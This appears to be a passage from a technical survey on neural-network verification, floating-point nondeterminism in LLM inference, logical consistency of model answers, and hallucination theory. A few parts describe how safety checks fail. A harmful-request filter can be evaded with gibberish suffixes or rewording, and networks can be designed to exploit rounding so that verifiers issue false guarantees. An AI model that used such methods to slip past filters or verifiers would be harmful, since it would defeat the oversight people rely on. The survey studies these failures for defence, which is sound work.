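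| Data and method | Allowed change | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues | 2/255 in every value | 80.1% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues | 8/255 in every value | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | total distance 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | total distance 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |

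The ImageNet results look better partly because the allowed change is small. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness level (1/255) moves the picture a distance of √150,528/255 ≈ 1.5. A radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover that change.

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, nearly 60,000 times as many as the network that De Palma and colleagues verified and over 1,000 times as many as the smoothed system. Smoothing could in principle be applied to a model of that size, but 100,000 runs for each answer would take a great deal of computation, and Gaussian noise can't be added to words.

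### Which changes should count?

For text, researchers specify a set of allowed edits instead of a distance. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace each word of a film review with any word from a list of similar words. A review with 20 replaceable words and four alternatives for each has 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, versions, too many to check one by one. So they gave each word a range that covers all its alternatives and used interval propagation. Their small networks were still about 75% accurate under the worst substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained ones.

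A different guarantee works for models of any size. Suppose a filter blocks harmful requests, and an attacker tries to evade it by adding up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of one. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed checking the full text, then erasing the last token, the last two and so on up to 20, and checking each shortened version. The request is blocked if the filter flags any version. One of the versions is the original request, so if the filter would have blocked that, the attack fails. The proof takes two lines and doesn't depend on how the filter works. The method needs 21 checks per request and blocks more harmless requests by mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

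The same limit applies to images, where a small distance only approximates "looks the same". Moving a picture of a fence one pixel to the left can change many values from black to white, far beyond any radius in the table, though a person sees the same fence. Conversely, in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits within a network's certified radius until people read some of them as different digits. The network kept its original answers, as had been proved, so it was wrong about those digits.

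Verifiers can handle some other sets of changes, such as all rotations by up to ten degrees, once someone has written them as formulas. But nobody has a formula for "shows a dog", and Bollig notes that anyone who did probably wouldn't need a neural network. "Means the same to a person" also has no accepted formal definition, so a proof can cover a list of synonyms or a range of pixel values, but not every paraphrase of a sentence.

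## Does a proof about a network hold for the program that runs?

Most verifiers ignore rounding in the program that runs the network. The size of the rounding error can depend on the processor, and even on what else the processor is doing.

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point, as in 3.45 × 10³, but in binary. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 10¹⁶ neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. The exact value of 10¹⁶ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 10¹⁶. Therefore

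(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Neural networks usually run with fewer digits. Single precision (FP32) keeps 24 binary digits and FP16 keeps 11. BF16, a common format for language models, keeps only 8 but has a wider range of exponents than FP16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart.

Each unit in a large network adds up thousands of products. A graphics processor divides these sums among many cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on how much work there is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers. If the server is handling one request, one core can compute a + b while another computes c + d. If it is handling four, each core can take whole requests and add a, b, c and d in turn. The last digits of one user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

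Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the result of a matrix multiplication changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A popular explanation for the varying results is that cores finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same bits every time.

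### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a score. At "temperature zero" the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two responses differ in one token, they tend to drift further apart, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

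Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems varied between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across set-ups was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The cause is usually a near-tie between the two most likely next words. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

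Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the task. For one model, 19% of school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. But the text can differ without changing the result. When the same model wrote short programs, only 26% were identical in the two formats, though 98% had the same test outcome.

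### What sameness costs

Running everything in FP32 removes most of these differences, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative stores the weights in BF16 and converts each to FP32 just before use. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and under 3.4% of answers still vary. Du and colleagues recompute only the last layer in FP32, and only when the two highest scores nearly tie. This adds less than 4% to the running time and raises the share of identical outputs by up to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappears in batches of eight or more.

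Neither method guarantees identical answers. That guarantee requires a fixed order of addition. A kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics processor, and batch-invariant kernels fix the order by dividing each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with a better one. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of requests served fell by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch slowed down and output fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) puts the added delay of its own kernels at only about 1.8%.

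Zhao and colleagues use the fast kernels and keep the batch size constant instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to that size with dummy entries. A step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for the ordinary system and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the processor, the kernel version, the number format or the way the model is divided among processors.

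Software may not be deterministic even in its deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four gave different scores in every kind of test, such as changing the batch or reading a long prompt in pieces.

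Qin and colleagues then built a serving program, also called Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and the same state of the random-number generator always give the same scores, bit for bit. The program passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either program's default mode. The theorem doesn't establish that the scores are correct, since a program that always gave the same wrong scores would also satisfy it.

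### Two kinds of soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs are always true of the exact network. It is practically sound if they are true of every output the deployed program could return. The sum above shows why a verifier can be theoretically sound but not practically sound.

Suppose a verifier bounds the sum of 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 by adding them in that order. Every step is exact, so both its lower and upper bounds are 1. A program that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0, which is outside the proved bounds. If the verifier had followed the program's order and rounded its bounds outwards, it would have put 10¹⁶ + 1 between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the answer between 0 and 2, a range that contains both results. A verifier that isn't given the order would have to find the order that produces the most extreme result, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard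 in general.

The problem has appeared in real tools. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard tested the complete verifier MIPVerify against five ways of computing the same layers in the PyTorch library (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*). In 82 of 320 attempts, they found a pair of images that the running network put in different classes, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The incomplete verifier CROWN has looser bounds and did not certify any of the borderline handwritten digits, but it also gave false guarantees for a network designed to trigger them.

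In 2025, Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. None was practically sound, because each missed harmful behaviour that some precision or order of addition would cause. One of the networks classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in one environment and almost none in another.

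These networks were malicious by design, and ordinary ones are much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers and found none for any test image at the usual distances. Murray did find some for specially chosen images, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and at least about 8% of those for CIFAR-10 were false. A team that trained its own network therefore has less to worry about than one that downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to vet it.

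Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier that issued these false certificates, and they wrote it with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. Its proof has no error, but it assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, as they acknowledged.

### Putting the rounding into the proof

The most direct fix is to widen a verifier's bounds at each step by the largest possible rounding error. DeepPoly and DeepZ already do this, but for their own precision and order of addition, which may differ from the deployed program's. Szász and colleagues expect a practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions, ideally a deterministic program whose order of addition, precision and rounding rules are all known. Widening the bounds also means the verifier can prove less, because the added error margins build up from layer to layer. Another approach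 translates the network into C code and applies general software verifiers. These handle rounding precisely but, according to Murray, solve few problems even for networks with at most 170,000 parameters.

Murray adds the rounding error to the certificate as a separate term. Let m be the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted label and that of another label. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the exact margin can change per unit of distance, so in exact arithmetic the prediction is safe within a distance ε if m is greater than Lε. No such constant exists for the rounded network, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. The new condition, for every other label, is

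m̂ − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where m̂ is the margin the program actually computes. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. The argument goes from the computed margin to the exact one at the original input, uses L to reach the altered input, and then returns to the computed margin there, so it pays for rounding twice.

The error limits come from a classical result. When a program adds n products in any order, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. The value of u is 2⁻²⁴ for FP32 and 2⁻¹¹ for FP16. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.02% in FP32, where the method works well, and 348% in FP16, where it certifies nothing.

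The table gives certified accuracy in percent for this method and for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. "With measurements" means the certifier also ran the network in double precision to measure the actual rounding errors.

| Network | Error-term method, exact | Error-term method, FP32 | FP32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
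| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |

The comparison favors GPUPoly, which had to cover a smaller set of changes and, in the version tested, left out some of the FP32 rounding. The error-term method took at most 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. It covers fully connected networks with ReLU and a few similar activation functions, but not sigmoid units, whose computation involves further rounding. It assumes the standard rounding rules and checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

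### Whole numbers instead

Integer addition gives the same result in every order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. If a network multiplies 8-bit integers and adds 4,096 of the products, the sum is at most about 67 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit integer. The verifier and the deployed program can then agree exactly. They may still disagree if the program stores the weights as small integers but converts them back to floating-point numbers before adding.

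Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose all inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/16 and all weights are multiples of 1/8. Every exact sum is then a multiple of 1/128. If the program's error is certain to stay below 1/256, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/128 removes the error. This method requires a proof of that error limit and a network trained to stay accurate with such coarse numbers. In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered robust training of quantised networks relatively unexplored. The proof itself may not get easier, since verifying properties of individual bits can be PSPACE-hard.

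### What the proof takes on trust

Formally verifying the certifier addresses a different risk, a bug in the tool, but it can make the certifier slow. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions and needed tens of hours to compute the constants for CIFAR-10, whereas Murray needed 19.5 seconds using double precision with a proved limit on its rounding error. Murray checked this theory in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct. At present, users have to choose between a verified program that ignores the network's rounding and an unverified one that accounts for it.

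The compiler sits below the certifier and turns source code into instructions for the processor. Qin and colleagues prove their theorem about kernels written in the language Triton, but they trust its compiler to preserve the order of operations. They also trust the translation between the two halves of their proof, one about the serving program and the other about the kernels.

Kernels optimized for speed can break a proof's assumptions. Some image networks compute certain layers with Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm that has larger rounding errors. TensorFlow replaces extremely small FP32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor instead. A software update that selects a different kernel can therefore invalidate a certificate even if the weights stay the same.

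The hardware has to round as the theorem assumes. Graphics processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that different instructions for these circuits may add numbers in different orders internally. Many of these instructions also multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which Murray's error terms don't yet cover. A faulty chip can also return a wrong number even if the software is correct.

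Finally, a robustness certificate applies to the numbers that enter the network, after other software has decoded the photograph, cropped it, resized it and rescaled its brightness. If the phone's software resizes pictures differently from the developer's, the network may receive numbers outside the certified distance, even though both pictures look the same on the screen.

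## Will a language model's answers agree with one another?

A fixed order of addition makes a program give the same answer to the same prompt, but it doesn't help when the prompt has the same meaning in different words. People who use a chatbot expect its answers to agree in at least three ways, all of them forms of logical rather than statistical consistency:

- Rewording a question doesn't change the answer.
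- The answers can all be true together. A chatbot that puts Oslo north of Berlin and Berlin north of Rome doesn't put Rome north of Oslo.
- Stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, if it answers "yes" to everything, rewording a question never changes its answer, but it contradicts itself whenever someone asks about both a claim and its negation.

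### A bet that always loses

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and a company treats these numbers as fair prices for bets. The company pays 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the company pays 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whatever happens. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it would sell both tickets for 0.90 and pay out 1. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that prices allow no sure loss of this kind if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

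Incoherent probabilities are also worse forecasts than they need to be. Replacing probabilities of 0.6 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation with 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.41 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is false. But coherent forecasts can still be useless, like a 50% chance of rain every day.

### Why training doesn't enforce agreement

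Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token of existing text. Its next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so the model defines a coherent probability distribution over texts, but not over facts. "Will it rain? Yes" and "Will it stay dry? Yes" are different texts, and both can be common. Suppose "yes" makes up 60% of the answers to the first question in the training text and 50% of the answers to the second. The model gets the lowest loss by reproducing those percentages, even though they add up to more than 100%, because the loss has no term that compares the two answers.

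Checking one claim against its negation is easy, but a model's answers can pass every small check and still be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to Ann and Ben voting on opposite sides of a referendum, and the same probability to Ben and Cara, and to Ann and Cara. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.7.

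Deciding whether answers written as logical formulas can all be true together is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If the answers have probabilities, the problem is to decide whether some weighting of the 2ⁿ possible true-or-false combinations of n facts gives every stated probability. This is at least as hard, because satisfiability is the case where every stated probability is 1. George Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed in 1988 that it is also NP-complete. If a suitable weighting exists, at least one uses no more than one combination beyond the number of stated probabilities, so a solution is short enough to check quickly.

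### Tests on forecasts and rewordings

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built groups of logically related questions from prediction markets and news articles. They asked models each question separately, then calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. In their calculation, prices move as the trader buys, so a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 yields a profit of only about 0.01. They counted any profit of at least 0.01 as a failure.

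OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions and 52% on news questions. It failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on market questions and 53% on news questions. When one event implied another, it gave the implied event too low a probability in 27% of cases on market questions and 18% on news questions. Paleka and colleagues also tried to correct the forecasts of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, by adjusting related answers to fit one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

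In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One reformulation, the contrapositive, turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it got all five versions right, which is stricter than requiring its answers to agree. The last column of the table shows the share of questions on which a model would be consistent if it were as accurate on each reformulation as on the original question and its errors were independent.

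| Model | Original right | All five right | All five, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

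Getting five answers right is harder than getting one right, so scores drop from the first column to the second. The drop is larger than independent errors would predict only for the two GPT-5.4 models without reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contrapositives (72.4%) and double negation (84.6%), and very little with a change to the passive voice (98.7%). More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with nested negations but hurt it on questions about "all" and "some", where it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong each time.

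Chains of inference were easier. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning got all five versions right for every multi-step question and for 94% of syllogisms. But those questions state their premises, so they don't test whether a model's separate beliefs are transitive. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a test of transitivity that compares a model's judgements that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal with its judgement that a golden retriever is a mammal.

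### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Language models' answers have agreed with one another on simple checks, though not for every recent model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. Li, He and Li also ran their own experiment on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. They asked whether each label was right and whether it was not. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off, the sum of the two written probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122 on average.

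When Li and colleagues instead used the probability that the same model's first token would be "yes", the average miss was 0.293. By this measure, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The written probabilities tended to add up to more than 1 and the first-token probabilities to less than 1, so the result depends partly on how researchers get a probability from the model. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

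A harder test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also gives a report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. To be consistent, it must give the report an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations. On 90 items, the overall probability a model gave differed from the one calculated from its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

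The other five models had average gaps of 0.15 to 0.37 in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, so averaging several answers would help. Much of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings. In all seven models, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so the check can flag doubtful answers even when nobody knows the right answer.

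Nearly all of Potash's models did well on the negation check that o1-mini failed more than half the time. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Potash's prompts contain the evidence, while Paleka and colleagues asked about future events. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

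### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that, for some arithmetic problems, no system can correctly answer every phrasing of the question unless it may decline to answer. The same research group also proved that some training problems have no computable solution.

In their example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver it at different rates, in the shortest possible time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is two seconds of the faster treatment. If both rates are 1/2, any split of the two seconds is right. The theorem assumes that:

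- each rate is given as a computer program that calculates it to any requested accuracy, so many different programs describe the same rate
- the AI is also a program, accepts questions of any length and always answers
- its answer must be within 0.1 of a correct one, whichever programs describe the rates
- exactly one problem in the collection has more than one right answer, here the one with equal rates.

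Under these assumptions, the AI gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. Roughly, someone who has the AI's code can put a copy of it inside the programs for the rates. The programs report equal rates while they run the AI on the question they are part of. Once it answers, they raise one rate slightly, in digits they haven't reported yet, to make the answer wrong.

The result is a paradox because an AI can solve the same problems if each has only one agreed description. It can store the description of the problem with equal rates and, for any other problem, calculate more digits until the rates differ.

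A system can avoid the conclusion by abstaining. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system with a time limit can always either give a correct answer with a proof or say "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every problem that has a single right answer. It always abstains when the rates are equal, but no program without a time limit can abstain in exactly those cases.

The assumption about programs is the easiest to dispute. People usually write rates as fractions or decimals, which are simple to compare, so the paradox doesn't arise. The question guaranteed to make an AI fail can also be nearly as long as the AI's program, plus up to 3,300 characters if it is written in MATLAB. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, that is about two terabytes. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that does arithmetic, and that a person with a scroll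 bar can handle questions of any length. But a language model may have no separate part for arithmetic, and current models accept only a limited amount of text.

### Calibration and false statements

Contradictions can also reveal guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the date was known. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement alone showed that at least two were wrong.

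Their main theorem connects such errors, known as hallucinations, to a classification problem. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. A classifier sees an equal mixture of training text and random members of E, and calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

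rate of false output ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's output and the training text in how often statements are above the threshold.

The proof bounds twice the classification error, which is the share of E above the threshold plus the share of training text below it. Each false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of E above the threshold is at most the model's probability of producing one of those statements. The share of training text below the threshold is within δ of the share of the model's output below it. That output consists of false statements and at most |V| valid ones, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these up gives the bound.

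For birthdays, where no pattern helps, the bound depends on the fraction of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. If that fraction is 20%, δ is zero and there are a billion examples, then with 99% confidence the model answers at least 18.9% of birthday questions falsely. With a million examples, the bound falls to 7.7% because the allowance for chance is larger.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), the proof assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A weaker form lets these probabilities vary by a fixed factor. Many real facts don't fit these assumptions, because a model can infer them from others it has seen.

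A model can again avoid this conclusion by abstaining. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, but if the training text answers 90% of the questions, its δ is 0.9 and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and abstain otherwise. Pretraining favours a small δ, because a model with a large one could usually lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, but later training can change this.

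They also explain why false answers persist after that later training. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90%. The theorem about grading is about how to maximise a score and doesn't establish how any particular model behaves. Search tools can supply missing facts, but under the usual grading a model that finds nothing still has a higher expected score if it guesses.

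### What could guarantee agreement

A program outside the model can check its answers by translating each one into a logical formula and using a satisfiability solver to reject any that contradicts earlier ones. Although satisfiability is NP-complete, solvers often handle large practical cases quickly. If the answers are probabilities, the program can replace them with the nearest coherent set. These methods guarantee consistency only among the statements in the system, and only if the translation is right. The guarantee also requires adjusting all the answers together. Paleka and colleagues give the example of three paraphrases of one statement that were assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging each of the first two with the next gives 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

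*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) obtained coherent probabilities by imposing the laws of probability on a model's internal representations. Its results suggest that models lose useful information when they write their estimates as text.

A stricter system could assert a statement only if a checker such as Lean had accepted a proof of it. All its assertions would then follow from the same axioms, so they could not contradict one another unless the axioms did. This works for mathematics and for properties of programs, but not for tomorrow's weather or the meaning of a contract. Even there, the system would have to abstain whenever it found no proof.

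Even in mathematics, full coherence is an unrealistic standard for a program that assigns probabilities to unproved statements. The program would have to give every theorem a probability of 1 before anyone had proved it, and no program can do this for all of arithmetic while remaining coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard. It treats each statement as a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. Every day an algorithm sets prices for these shares, and the prices are its probabilities. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from those prices.

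If the algorithm kept pricing new claims at 0.6 and their negations at 0.5, a trader could earn 10 cents every day, without limit, by selling it both shares. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and that their probabilities become coherent in the limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this includes statements that can never be proved or refuted. The method values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not", so the prices of such a statement and its negation must still sum to 1 in the limit.

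The standard sets no deadline for coherence, so the probabilities can be incoherent at any given time. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody has shown that a trained language model meets the standard.

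## What can support these properties where proof is out of reach?

Nobody has proved that training makes a language model's answers coherent, or that a large image network ignores every change a person would overlook. Testing can support such claims, but showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of tests. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests drawn from the distribution it will meet in use, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.03% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, it would have to pass about three million such tests.

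Four research programmes look for other kinds of support.

| Programme | Evidence it offers | Main assumption | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Laws that predict measurements on typical networks | New networks resemble those already measured | Rules for choosing model size, data and learning rates |
| Singular learning theory | Theorems about Bayesian learning with unlimited data | Ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning | Exact values for simple networks, estimates for others |
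| Heuristic arguments | Estimates deduced from the weights and open to revision | Surprising behaviour has a reason that someone can find | Estimates for random networks that beat sampling |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Proofs of safety within a model of the world | The model doesn't understate the danger | Proofs for narrow engineering tasks |

### Laws in place of bounds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of training modelled on physics. It would predict averages accurately instead of bounding the worst case. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

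- Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
- Training becomes simpler in the limit of infinite width or depth.
- A few overall measurements, such as test loss and the curvature at the edge of stability, follow simple laws.
- Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training.
- Different networks behave alike. Image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

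One example of an exact solution comes from a network without non-linear functions. Suppose it must learn two separate patterns, of strengths 4 and 1, each through a product of two equal weights. With very small training steps, the product u for a pattern of strength s grows at the rate 2u(s − u). If both products start at 0.001, the strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45, so the network learns them one after the other. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first.

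Scaling laws have had the most practical influence. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same computation, and the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher.

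When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data recovered from the original paper's figures, the constant term rose from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla still came out ahead under the new fit, but by about half as much. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so the curve is more reliable near the measured models than far beyond them. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. A scaling law also predicts only average loss, and a model with a low average loss can still contradict itself.

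The work on training settings has a firmer theoretical basis. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. The theory is about infinitely wide networks, and doesn't fully explain how well the method works at ordinary widths.

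Sceptics object that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are inexpensive and let researchers record every weight, and that many more people now work on the problem. Sceptics also complain that solvable models are far too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories already help researchers set learning rates and design optimisers. Others say the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues agree that it needs one, alongside a theory of deep learning.

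They also consider the possibility that AI will understand itself before people understand it. In April 2026 they thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That forecast looks less secure after the autumn's results in complexity theory. Their other reply is that people who oversee AI systems need a theory that people can follow, which doesn't depend on the forecast.

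A harder problem is that these properties may not depend on typical behaviour. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in some small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this to keep the picture simple. But an attacker who alters an image is looking for a special case, so average-case laws are better suited to questions about generalisation and training than about robustness.

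### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory does prove theorems, but about a different learner. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior probability density φ(w) over all weights w, raises the density of those that predict the data well, and averages the predictions of all of them. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss on n examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The free energy is

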